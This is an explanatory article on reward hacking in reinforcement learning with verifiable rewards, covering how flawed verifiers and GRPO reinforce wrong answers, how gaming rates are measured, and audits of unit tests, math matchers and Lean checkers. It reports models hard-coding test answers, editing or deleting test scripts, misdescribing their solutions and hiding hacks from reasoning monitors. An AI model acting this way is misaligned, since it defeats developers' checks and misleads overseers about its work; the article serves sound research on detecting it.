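# How often AI models game imperfect automatic checkers as reinforcement learning proceeds

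## What is an automatic verifier, and what does it mean to game one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using a computer program, the verifier, to check each answer and return a reward when the answer passes. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may be a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with a reference answer. For a programming task, it is usually a set of unit tests, small checks that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

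Verifiers make mistakes, and some of those mistakes let wrong answers earn reward. Training can then make such answers more common. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much more common they become, how quickly this happens, and how much a better verifier changes the outcome.

### One round of training

A simple task might be to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete attempts. These attempts, called rollouts, differ because the model samples its words at random from a probability distribution. The verifier runs every rollout against its tests and returns a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts slightly more probable and the others slightly less, and the cycle repeats with new tasks.

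Large training runs repeat this process many times. To train R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run lasted 10,400 steps, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

What the designer wanted affects this cycle only through the verifier. Training raises the verifier reward, which is the score the verifier returns. The true reward is the score that a perfect check of the intended task would return. The two differ whenever the verifier makes a mistake. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, as when a correct median function returns 3.0 but the test compares text and expects 3. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, as when a function gives the right median only for lists of odd length and the tests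 include no list of even length. Gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means passing the verifier without solving the task, so it always involves a false positive.

The usual algorithm for turning rewards into updates is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. The score is the advantage:

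A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the rollout's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

Suppose the policy produces eight median functions, and the verifier accepts two of them: one correct function and one false positive. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Both accepted functions get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, so training reinforces the broken function as strongly as the correct one. Each rejected function gets about −0.58. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

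A perfect verifier would have given the correct function +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. The false positive therefore gets reinforced itself and weakens the reinforcement of the correct function. The effect is worse on a task that the policy cannot yet solve, because if the group has one false positive and no correct rollout, the false positive alone gets the +2.65. If the verifier accepts all eight rollouts, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no learning signal, however many of the eight are wrong.

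Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, go further and prove that, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, no monitor that uses only the training log can distinguish a run in which every accepted output is correct from one in which some are wrong. With the same verifier and the same outputs, the rewards, gradients and everything else in the log would be identical in both cases. Detecting gaming therefore takes information from outside the training loop, such as extra tests or a human reading the code. The measured rate also depends on which rollouts are counted. In the group above, gaming accounts for one in eight of all rollouts but half of the rewarded ones.

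### Three ways to pass without solving the task

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents work in a folder that contains the problem, most of the tests and the script that runs them, all of which the agents can edit. Its classification of what went wrong also applies well to training, although the study looked at finished products and involved no training.

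The mildest case is wrong code that passes incomplete tests. One example is the median function that handles only odd lengths. Others are what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as code that correctly computes answers for small inputs but returns a fixed guess for large ones. They call such code misaligned but not reward hacking, since it may be the best an agent can do. Wrong code that passes the verifier earns the reward whatever the agent's motive. On 145 problems with sound tests, 20.7% of submissions from Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4 model, were heuristic solutions, but only about 4% of submissions were heuristic solutions that passed the tests visible to the agent.

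Code can also fit only the particular cases tested. For example, a function meant to compute a median might recognise the test lists and return a stored answer for each. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking. It was rare on the 145 sound problems, where OpenAI's Codex did it once, and common on nine problems whose tests contradicted the task or rejected valid answers, where Codex did it four times. Some of those nine were practically impossible to pass honestly. The same behaviour occurs outside programming. In inductive reasoning, a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Moya and colleagues cite work in which RLVR-trained models often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example, which was all the verifier checked.

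The last kind of gaming changes the checker rather than the answer, by editing the expected results, deleting test cases or altering the script that runs them. A well-isolated verifier doesn't give the model the access this requires. With that access, one trick can work on every task, whereas a gap in the tests for the median function doesn't help on the next problem. This is a reason to study tampering and incomplete tests separately.

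Some cases are borderline. In EvilGenie, Google's Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its code had passed, and in one case modified the script before the final run. The submitted code was correct every time, so this was tampering but not gaming in the strict sense. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a different case, in which an agent asked to repair a bug finds the published fix online and submits it. A perfect check of the code would accept that fix, so submitting it is gaming only if the agent was meant to work out the repair itself, as the Qwen team believes it was.

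### Luck and learning

A single false positive is weak evidence that a model is gaming the verifier. A model that has never trained against a given set of tests will occasionally write a median function that fails on even-length lists but passes the tests. That pass is luck, because the bug had never been rewarded before. Several hundred updates later, the same bug may appear in most rollouts because earlier rewards raised its probability. The code can be identical in both cases, so the effect of training shows up only in rates measured over many rollouts and many steps.

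Whether a policy can learn to get wrong answers past a verifier depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic errors. A noisy verifier flips its verdict with some fixed probability, regardless of what the output contains. Wrong answers then earn reward at a constant rate throughout training, and those that pass share no feature the policy could learn to produce. A systematic error recurs for outputs with a certain property. For example, some of the paper's verifiers accept any number close enough to the right one, or any answer that contains a particular word. The policy can learn to produce such a property, and the proportion of wrong answers that pass can then rise.

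A systematic error in a verifier does not always lead to gaming. GRPO reinforces only what the policy has sampled, so a loophole that never appears in a rollout does no harm. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a systematic false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. By this definition, a missing unit test is a systematic error from the first step of training but may never become exploitable.

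*The Verification Horizon* draws the line somewhat differently, between false positives that come passively from poor tests and hacking in which the agent actively exploits leaked information. This distinction is useful for deciding what to block, but less useful for explaining how the rate of gaming changes during training, because an update that makes an accepted bug more likely has the same effect whether or not the model's written reasoning mentions the tests.

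### Why verifiable rewards looked safe

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, introduced the name RLVR. It replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with what it called a verification function. A reward model is a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers had seen policies exploit its weaknesses. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks partly because it had observed that neural reward models were susceptible to such hacking in large-scale training. In a later 1,700-step stage of the same project, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

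A rule seemed to have no such weak spots, because it has no learned weights and always returns the same verdict for the same answer. Gupta and Joshi quote the paper on PRIME, an early method, which called exact answer matching unhackable. They also quote an earlier survey that presented RLVR as practically eliminating reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Rules that match mathematical answers against a reference err mostly by rejecting correct ones, which slows learning but gives a policy little to exploit. A perfectly reliable check can still be gamed if it tests too little. A compiler, for example, confirms only that code compiles. Even the proof checker Lean, as Gupta and Joshi point out, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and that statement may not capture the intended problem.

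Papers raised doubts from the beginning. *DeepSeekMath* observed that all the training algorithms it compared treat the reward signal as fully reliable, and that even a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps contained about 20% wrong labels. *Tulu 3* itself reported over-optimisation. When its developers relaxed the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, average scores across their evaluations typically fell. The paper also shows over-optimised answers to prompts whose verifiers checked only whether the answer met stated constraints.

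The older view persists. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), still gives the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR. The only failure mode it lists is answers that pass without being correct, but that is a large exception. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) opens by stating that the verifier is exact in mathematics and code, then reports that a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against deliberately degraded verifiers hacks them. At the other extreme, *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy grows stronger. Experiments on one family of models can't establish a claim that broad, but it comes from a team that trains such models at scale.

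### Gradual or sudden: two results from 2022

The question of whether gaming grows gradually or appears suddenly predates RLVR, and two studies from 2022 supplied the patterns that people still have in mind. In one, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against learned reward models of several sizes and scored its answers with a larger, fixed reward model that stood in for human judgement. The larger model's scores rose and then fell along a smooth curve, R = d(α − β log d), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that optimise the policy directly, without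 a reward model.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested much simpler agents with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and the response to an epidemic. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly. In one of those four, a traffic simulation, larger networks learned to stop cars from merging onto a highway, which raised the average speed but left the stopped cars stuck on the ramp. These abrupt changes appeared between smaller and larger networks, each trained separately, so they are not evidence that gaming jumps partway through a single training run.

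## How is the rate of gaming measured during training?

Researchers have to measure gaming at many steps of a training run to find out whether it jumps partway through. They report several different quantities as the rate of gaming, and one can be four times as large as another on the same outputs. Studies also differ in how they decide that an accepted answer is wrong and in what they would call a sudden rise.

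### One batch, several rates

Suppose that at some training step the policy produces 1,000 rollouts, and the verifier, a weak set of unit tests, accepts and rewards 600 of them. The researchers then run a stronger test suite that isn't used for the reward, and 510 of the 600 pass it and 90 fail. Someone reads those 90 programs and finds that only 45 are wrong. The stronger suite rejected the other 45 by mistake, perhaps because it accepted only one of several valid outputs. Assume also that the 400 rollouts the weak tests rejected are all wrong, so none of them passes the stronger suite.

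| Quantity | Definition | Stronger suite as the truth | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming rate | Accepted wrong rollouts / all rollouts | 90/1,000 = 9% | 45/1,000 = 4.5% |
| False-positive share | Accepted wrong rollouts / rewarded rollouts | 90/600 = 15% | 45/600 = 7.5% |
| False-positive rate | Accepted wrong rollouts / all wrong rollouts | 90/490 = 18.4% | 45/445 = 10.1% |
| Reward gap | Mean verifier reward − mean true reward | 0.600 − 0.510 = 0.090 | 0.600 − 0.555 = 0.045 |

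The gaming rate describes the policy's behaviour as a whole, while the false-positive share is the proportion of rewarded outputs that are wrong. The false-positive rate is the probability that a wrong answer passes, which Gupta and Joshi write as the probability that the verifier returns 1 when the intended reward is 0. An audit could realistically halve the count of suspected false positives. Gupta and Joshi summarise work by Zhang, who inspected programs that extended tests had flagged as false positives and found that only about half were wrong.

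These quantities can diverge as the policy improves. Suppose that later in training 800 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, and a wrong program still has an 18.4% chance of passing. About 37 of the 200 wrong programs then pass, so the gaming rate has fallen from 9% to 3.7% even though each wrong program is as likely to pass as before. If 90 of the 200 pass instead, the gaming rate is still 9%, but the false-positive rate has risen to 45%. The gaming rate can therefore stay flat while the policy gets better at passing with wrong answers. A rising false-positive rate doesn't prove that the policy has learned to exploit the checker, though, because a stronger policy may make subtler mistakes that weak tests miss more often.

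The reward gap equals the gaming rate only if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. In general, it equals false positives minus false negatives, each as a share of all rollouts. If a verifier wrongly accepted 90 of 1,000 rollouts and wrongly rejected another 90, the gap would be zero even though the gaming rate was 9%. Moya and colleagues plot correctness against verifier reward in their simulations, which shows when correctness falls while the reward keeps rising, but these plots also capture only the net effect of the two errors.

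Some studies count attempts as well as successes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies on programming problems where the policy could replace the tests. Their "hack" label covers wrong code that passed because the policy replaced the tests, wrong code with a failed attempt to weaken the tests, and correct code where the policy weakened the tests anyway. Suppose that 30 of the rejected rollouts in the batch of 1,000 included a failed attempt to weaken the tests, and that in 20 of the correct ones the policy weakened them needlessly. Adding these to the 45 audited cases would raise the rate from 4.5% to 9.5%.

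The right count depends on the purpose. A rate meant to show what training reinforces can leave out failed attempts, because their wrong answers earn no reward and training tends to discourage them. But correct code that also tampers does earn reward, so training reinforces the tampering along with the solution. Someone watching for early signs of trouble would want to count both failed attempts and tampering in correct code.

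The denominator isn't always clear in published figures. In EvilGenie, the benchmark of coding agents with editable tests, Gabor and colleagues found that 4.2% of Claude Code's submissions on the sound problems passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. These cases made up 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests. Anthropic had reported 5% for the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own coding tasks, but Gabor and colleagues could not tell which denominator Anthropic had used. The choice of what to count made a larger difference. A language model judge labelled 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

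### Deciding which accepted answers are wrong

Researchers can measure gaming with the most certainty on toy tasks. In arithmetic, for example, a short program can compute the correct result, so researchers can train the policy against a deliberately weakened checker and score every rollout with an exact one, using very little extra computation. Egashira, Vero and colleagues built their flawed verifiers on tasks of this kind. However, the loophole in such a checker is one the researchers planted themselves, and its frequency and difficulty may not resemble those of flaws in real test suites.

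Another way to be certain that a model gamed the tests is to make honest success impossible. Gabor and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, which uses unit tests altered to contradict the task, so any submission that passes must have gamed them. This method gives little evidence about gaming on tasks that a model could solve honestly, and it misses failed attempts at gaming. The rates also depend on the kind of contradiction. On altered programming-contest problems, ImpossibleBench recorded about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4, while EvilGenie recorded 44% and 33% on its nine ambiguous problems, which have faulty tests, though nine problems is a very small sample. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

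Gaming on ordinary programming tasks is usually measured with held-out tests, a model judge or a check for edited files. EvilGenie compared all three on 154 problems and three agents, for 462 submissions in total. The researchers set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They reviewed 27 suspicious cases by hand and assumed that unflagged submissions were clean, after checking a sample of them.

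Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Those four belong in the gaming rate because their code did not fully solve the task, although they would be false alarms for anyone looking for intent to game the tests.

Some wrong programs also pass held-out tests. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions on sound problems passed every visible and hidden test, because both sets came from an original suite that covered the range of inputs poorly. Those three were 4.7% of the 64 Claude Code submissions that passed every test on those problems. If the same proportion of the 510 rollouts that passed the stronger suite in the worked batch were wrong, another 24 would be gaming and the audited rate would rise from 4.5% to 6.9%. An audit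 that covers only the flagged rollouts therefore gives a lower bound on the rate of gaming.

The model judge, GPT-5, did better. It classified each solution after reading the problem statement and the submitted code. On the sound problems, it raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers could tell, missed no hacks. On the ambiguous ones, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Overall, it missed 2 of the 12 confirmed hacks among the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge could not see the tests, so code written to match the incorrect one probably looked like an honest mistake. An older judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed 6 of the 12. Twelve hacks are enough to distinguish a poor judge from a good one, but too few to rank the good ones.

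Contest problems are short and self-contained, which probably makes judging easier. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Their own false-alarm rate was 1% and their miss rate was 16.7%. They add that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

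A judge with error rates like METR's would make a training curve start too high and reach 50% too late. If 1% of rollouts involved gaming, the judge would flag about 5.4% of all rollouts, mostly in error. Later in the run, its misses would matter more, and it would not flag 50% of rollouts until about 58% involved gaming.

In EvilGenie, the check for edited files flagged only six submissions, all from Gemini CLI, which had tampered with the test files but written correct code. Used alone to measure gaming in the strict sense, the check would have produced six false positives and no true positives. It also can't detect hard-coded answers, the form of reward hacking seen in Codex and Claude Code, because they leave the test files unchanged. The check is more useful when the loophole under study is the ability to alter the tests, but it still needs a separate test of whether the code works.

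Gabor and colleagues judged the other methods against human reading, but human reading is slow, and a hurried reader can be misled. In a tentative evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed the rollouts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, reporting slightly different numbers from those in the code. Auditors therefore need to check the code itself rather than the model's account of it.

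The same caution applies to a model's written reasoning, which researchers often search for signs of gaming because intentions are easier to spot there than in code. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Hacking-related wording fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. With that change in share, a monitor that counted only openly stated hacks would have recorded a fall of about 28% even if the number of hacks had stayed constant. In a comparable run without that pressure, hacking-related wording stayed roughly level, so reasoning may be a better guide when the reward does not depend on it.

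### A test for "sudden"

"Sudden" needs a definition that a training curve can fail to meet. A simple one uses the rise time, the number of steps between the points where the gaming rate first reaches 10% and 90% of its final level, and compares it with the length of the run:

relative rise time = (t₉₀ − t₁₀) / T

Here t₁₀ and t₉₀ are the two steps and T is the total number of steps. There is no standard cut-off, but it would be hard to call a rise gradual if it takes less than a tenth of the run, or sudden if it takes more than half. The length of the rise in steps also matters, because a 40-step rise takes up 40% of a 100-step run but only 4% of a 1,000-step run.

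The measure works only if the rate has levelled off by the end of training. Otherwise the "final level" is just the rate when the researchers stopped training. A high starting rate is also a problem. If gaming begins at 5% of rollouts and ends at 40%, it has already passed a tenth of its final level before training starts, so the calculation should use the increase from 5% instead.

Sampling noise makes both crossing points uncertain. If 1,000 rollouts were independent, a measured rate of 9% would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. But rollouts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among an answer checker's failures across eight rollouts on one problem. If gaming clusters as strongly, 1,000 rollouts, eight on each of 125 tasks, provide about as much information as 212 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about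 2 percentage points.

Smoothing the curve reduces noise but makes any jump look more gradual. A 20-step moving average turns an instantaneous jump into a rise of about 16 steps. Researchers who run their stronger tests only every 50 steps also can't use those tests to distinguish a jump from a rise that takes 40 steps.

Averaging over runs can distort the apparent trend far more. For example, gaming might start at different times by chance in three 300-step runs with identical settings. In each run, the rate rises linearly from 0 to 90% over 20 steps, starting at step 60 in run A, step 140 in run B and step 220 in run C.

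| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 150 | 90% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| 230 | 90% | 90% | 45% | 75% |
| 250 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Every run has a rise time of 16 steps, about 5% of its length. The average of the runs reaches a tenth of its final level at step 66 and nine-tenths at step 234, a rise time of 168 steps, or 56% of the run. With three runs the average still looks like a staircase, but with thirty it could look like a smooth slope, and a reader who saw only that slope would conclude that gaming grows gradually in each run. Plotting each run separately avoids this problem, as does aligning the curves at their halfway points before averaging them.

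The average across runs can also settle at a rate that no single run shows. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments in which Li trained a policy on mathematics problems against a language-model judge, using ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and these answers became fixed within about 170 steps. If gaming were nearly total in those five runs and rare in the others, the average would level off near one half.

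A single run's gaming rate is an average over tasks, so it can rise slowly even if the model learns to game each task abruptly. This could happen if the model finds a different gap in the tests for each problem, at different training steps. If it finds one trick that works on every task, the overall rate would jump too. Researchers need a record of gaming for each task to tell whether a slow overall rise reflects gradual or abrupt learning on individual tasks.

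Onset summarises a run by the step at which gaming reaches a chosen threshold, so it depends on the threshold. In run A the choice hardly matters, because the rate first reaches 25% at step 66 and 50% at step 72. But for the average of the three runs, the same thresholds give steps 77 and 154.

The choice of threshold can reverse which of two runs appears to start gaming first. Suppose gaming in a fourth run climbs steadily from 0 to 60% over 300 steps. It reaches 25% at step 125, before run B does at step 146, but it reaches 50% only at step 250, long after run B does at step 152. A run that levelled off at 40% would have an onset only under the lower threshold. Deng and colleagues use a threshold of 50% and assign the last step of training to runs that never reach it, so those runs look the same as runs that reach it at the very end.

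The estimated onset of gaming can depend heavily on the thresholds used to define it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for a particular format. They defined onset as the point when the reward gap and the proportion of high-scoring answers with the favoured feature had both reached set thresholds, and they tried 12 pairs of thresholds on each run. In one fast run, every pair put the onset between steps 91 and 95. In a run with the format bonus, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the proportion of high-scoring answers with the favoured format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

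## How often do tests and checkers accept wrong answers before training starts?

Developers can estimate a verifier's errors before training by running it on a fixed set of outputs and independently determining which are correct. The results of these static audits vary widely by type of verifier. Unit tests often accept wrong programs, while rule-based checkers of mathematical answers rarely accept wrong answers but reject some correct ones. Proof checkers are highly reliable, but they check only whether a proof establishes the formal statement they receive. Error rates also depend on which outputs are used, because tests that catch most accidental mistakes may still accept code written to fool them.

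### Short programming problems

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021, came with an average of 9.6 tests per problem. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded this about 80-fold, to an average of 764. They had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each problem, used a program to alter these to produce many more, and compared each submission's results with those of a reference solution. Across 26 models, the largest relative drop in pass rate was between 19% and 29%, depending on how many attempts a model was allowed.

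GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 problems) to 76.2% (125 problems) on the larger suite. If the larger suite is right, the original tests had accepted 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs. StarCoder, a much weaker model, wrote 116 wrong programs, and the original tests accepted only 8 of them. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder for weak tests to catch. But stronger models didn't always have more wrong programs accepted. The original tests accepted 16 of ChatGPT's 60 wrong programs but only 7 of 54 from Phind-CodeLlama, which scored slightly higher on the larger suite.

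Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, equivalent to 11% of the problems, and rewrote the solutions before using them as ground truth. One solution rejected 31 December as a date because of a missing bracket, and none of the original tests revealed this.

### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source project. Hidden tests from the project's own fix decide whether the agent's patch passes. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan (2026, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a patch that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan gave the model the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch.

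Of 127 patches, 25 passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. The first version of Rajan's paper therefore reported 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi repeat as 28.5%. Rajan later compared the passing patches with the real fixes, first as text and then by running both on a range of inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the real fix, so the corrected figure is 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%.

That figure depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix on 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs. Without the excerpt from the correct patch, which a policy in training wouldn't see, the rate was 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the real fix isn't always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs described in the problem report lowers the rates to 8.2%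 for Sonnet 4, 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.2% for Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt.

The figure Gupta and Joshi give for Rajan's result on R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks built for training, also needs correcting. They give at least 25%, but Rajan's current version reports between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks, or 12.5% to 25%. The count is a range because, on two of the four tasks, the model's description of every passing patch matched the real fix, and Rajan had not kept the full patches needed to check.

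All these figures count tasks on which at least one deliberate attempt succeeded. Three audits instead estimate the proportion of wrong patches among ordinary passing ones. Rajan examined patches that other developers had kept as training data because they passed the tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, sampled patches from Qwen3.5-9B on tasks from SWE-Gym, another training collection. SWE-ABS added tests to SWE-bench Verified and reran earlier submissions, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

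| Audit | Passing patches examined | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-smith data | 873 that differed from the real fix | Different result on a case in the problem report, and a model reviewer called it wrong | 6.9% |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym data | 485 that differed from the real fix | Same | 5.4% |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | Same, with stricter review | 2.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | 1,854 distinct patches | Two model families called it wrong, and a script showed that it broke working behaviour | 26.1% |
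| SWE-ABS, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | Failed the added tests | 19.8% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the third column. Zhang and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it fixes the reported problem but breaks something else. Rajan's reviewers saw such a patch only if it behaved differently from the real fix on a case in the report. Of the 873 SWE-smith patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the real fix on at least one input. People checked few of these verdicts. Two of Zhang's co-authors read 15 of the supposed false positives; one judged 10 of the patches wrong and the other judged 12 wrong. At those rates, the 26.1% would fall to between 17% and 21%. The true figure could also be higher, because the rule ignores incomplete fixes and a further 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined.

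Tests for real software also reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks had at least one test that a reasonable fix would fail. They confirmed each case by writing such a fix and running it. One task required a warning without specifying its wording, but the test accepted only the project's exact sentence.

### Adding tests and checkers

Having a model write more tests to fix weak ones can introduce new errors. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour. If used as a reward, these tests would replace false positives with false negatives. Asking a second model which wrong patches the tests blocked did little to help. In a run without any check against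 the correct patch, its verdicts implied that seven of eight vulnerable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Running each new test on the reference patch takes little effort and filters out the worst tests, which reject even that patch. It doesn't catch tests that accept the reference patch but reject other valid solutions. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before reporting results and found 53 with added tests of this kind.

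Tests that engineers have carefully repaired also accept some wrong answers. An automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro for revision, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes the repaired benchmark. Rajan then sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and got wrong patches to pass the tests on 23 of them.

Model-written checkers can work well on narrower tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the researchers reviewed 101 answers that these programs accepted and found 99 valid. Counterexamples are probably easier to check than software repairs because each is a specific object that a program can test by calculation.

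### Mathematical answers

A rule-based answer checker, or matcher, rejects a correct answer if its rules don't cover the form the answer is written in. It accepts a wrong answer only if its rules treat two different values as equal or extract the wrong part of the text, so wrong answers are accepted much less often than correct ones are rejected.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three widely used matchers accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. The matchers graded answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and their verdicts were compared with GPT-4o's labels. Those labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a particularly hard set of problems.

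*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger figure, but as a share of rejected answers rather than of all answers. Of 226,000 answers that a matcher had rejected, all from a 7-billion-parameter model, two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct. A manual check of 200 answers they had judged correct found one mistake. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as writing an interval instead of an inequality.

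Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was certainly an error and no labels were needed. Four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one matcher's wrong rejections, and adding a full stop at the end was enough to cause one. Models don't produce all such variants equally often, so these percentages are not error rates on real outputs.

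One of the four matchers also had a systematic false positive. It accepted any number whose relative error was at most one part in 10,000:

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

The matcher accepts answers within a margin that grows with the reference answer. It rejects 501 when the reference is 500, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one, and the matcher accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the others, for an overall rate of 16%. If the reference were one million, the same rule would accept anything within 100, so a good estimate could pass for an exact solution.

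### Formal proofs

Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each proof, can't detect mistakes in translating the original problem into a formal statement. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. If a translation introduces contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows, and a model can "prove" the result without doing the intended mathematics.

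*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them backed by a machine-checked proof of the fault. ProverBench alone accounted for 208 of those 398. Dividing these counts by the number of problems wouldn't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and one problem can trigger several warnings.

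Some faults make a statement impossible to prove instead of letting wrong answers through. Two provers had solved none of 20 such statements. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak are instead too easy to prove, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of one benchmark.

The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean made some proofs appear accepted without the usual kernel check, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that it affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 problems from a university mathematics competition and checked the compiled proofs for hidden use of an unproved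 placeholder. At 128 attempts per problem, they had to discard 8 successes from plain sampling and 19 from a tree search. By comparison, another prover solved 22 of the problems by plain sampling with the same number of attempts.

DeepSeek had already trained that model by reinforcement learning, so these counts are better evidence of what training can lead to than of how often an untrained model would pass by accident. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes another prover, identifies nine kinds of fake proof that compile and adds a check that compares the structure of each submission with the original problem.

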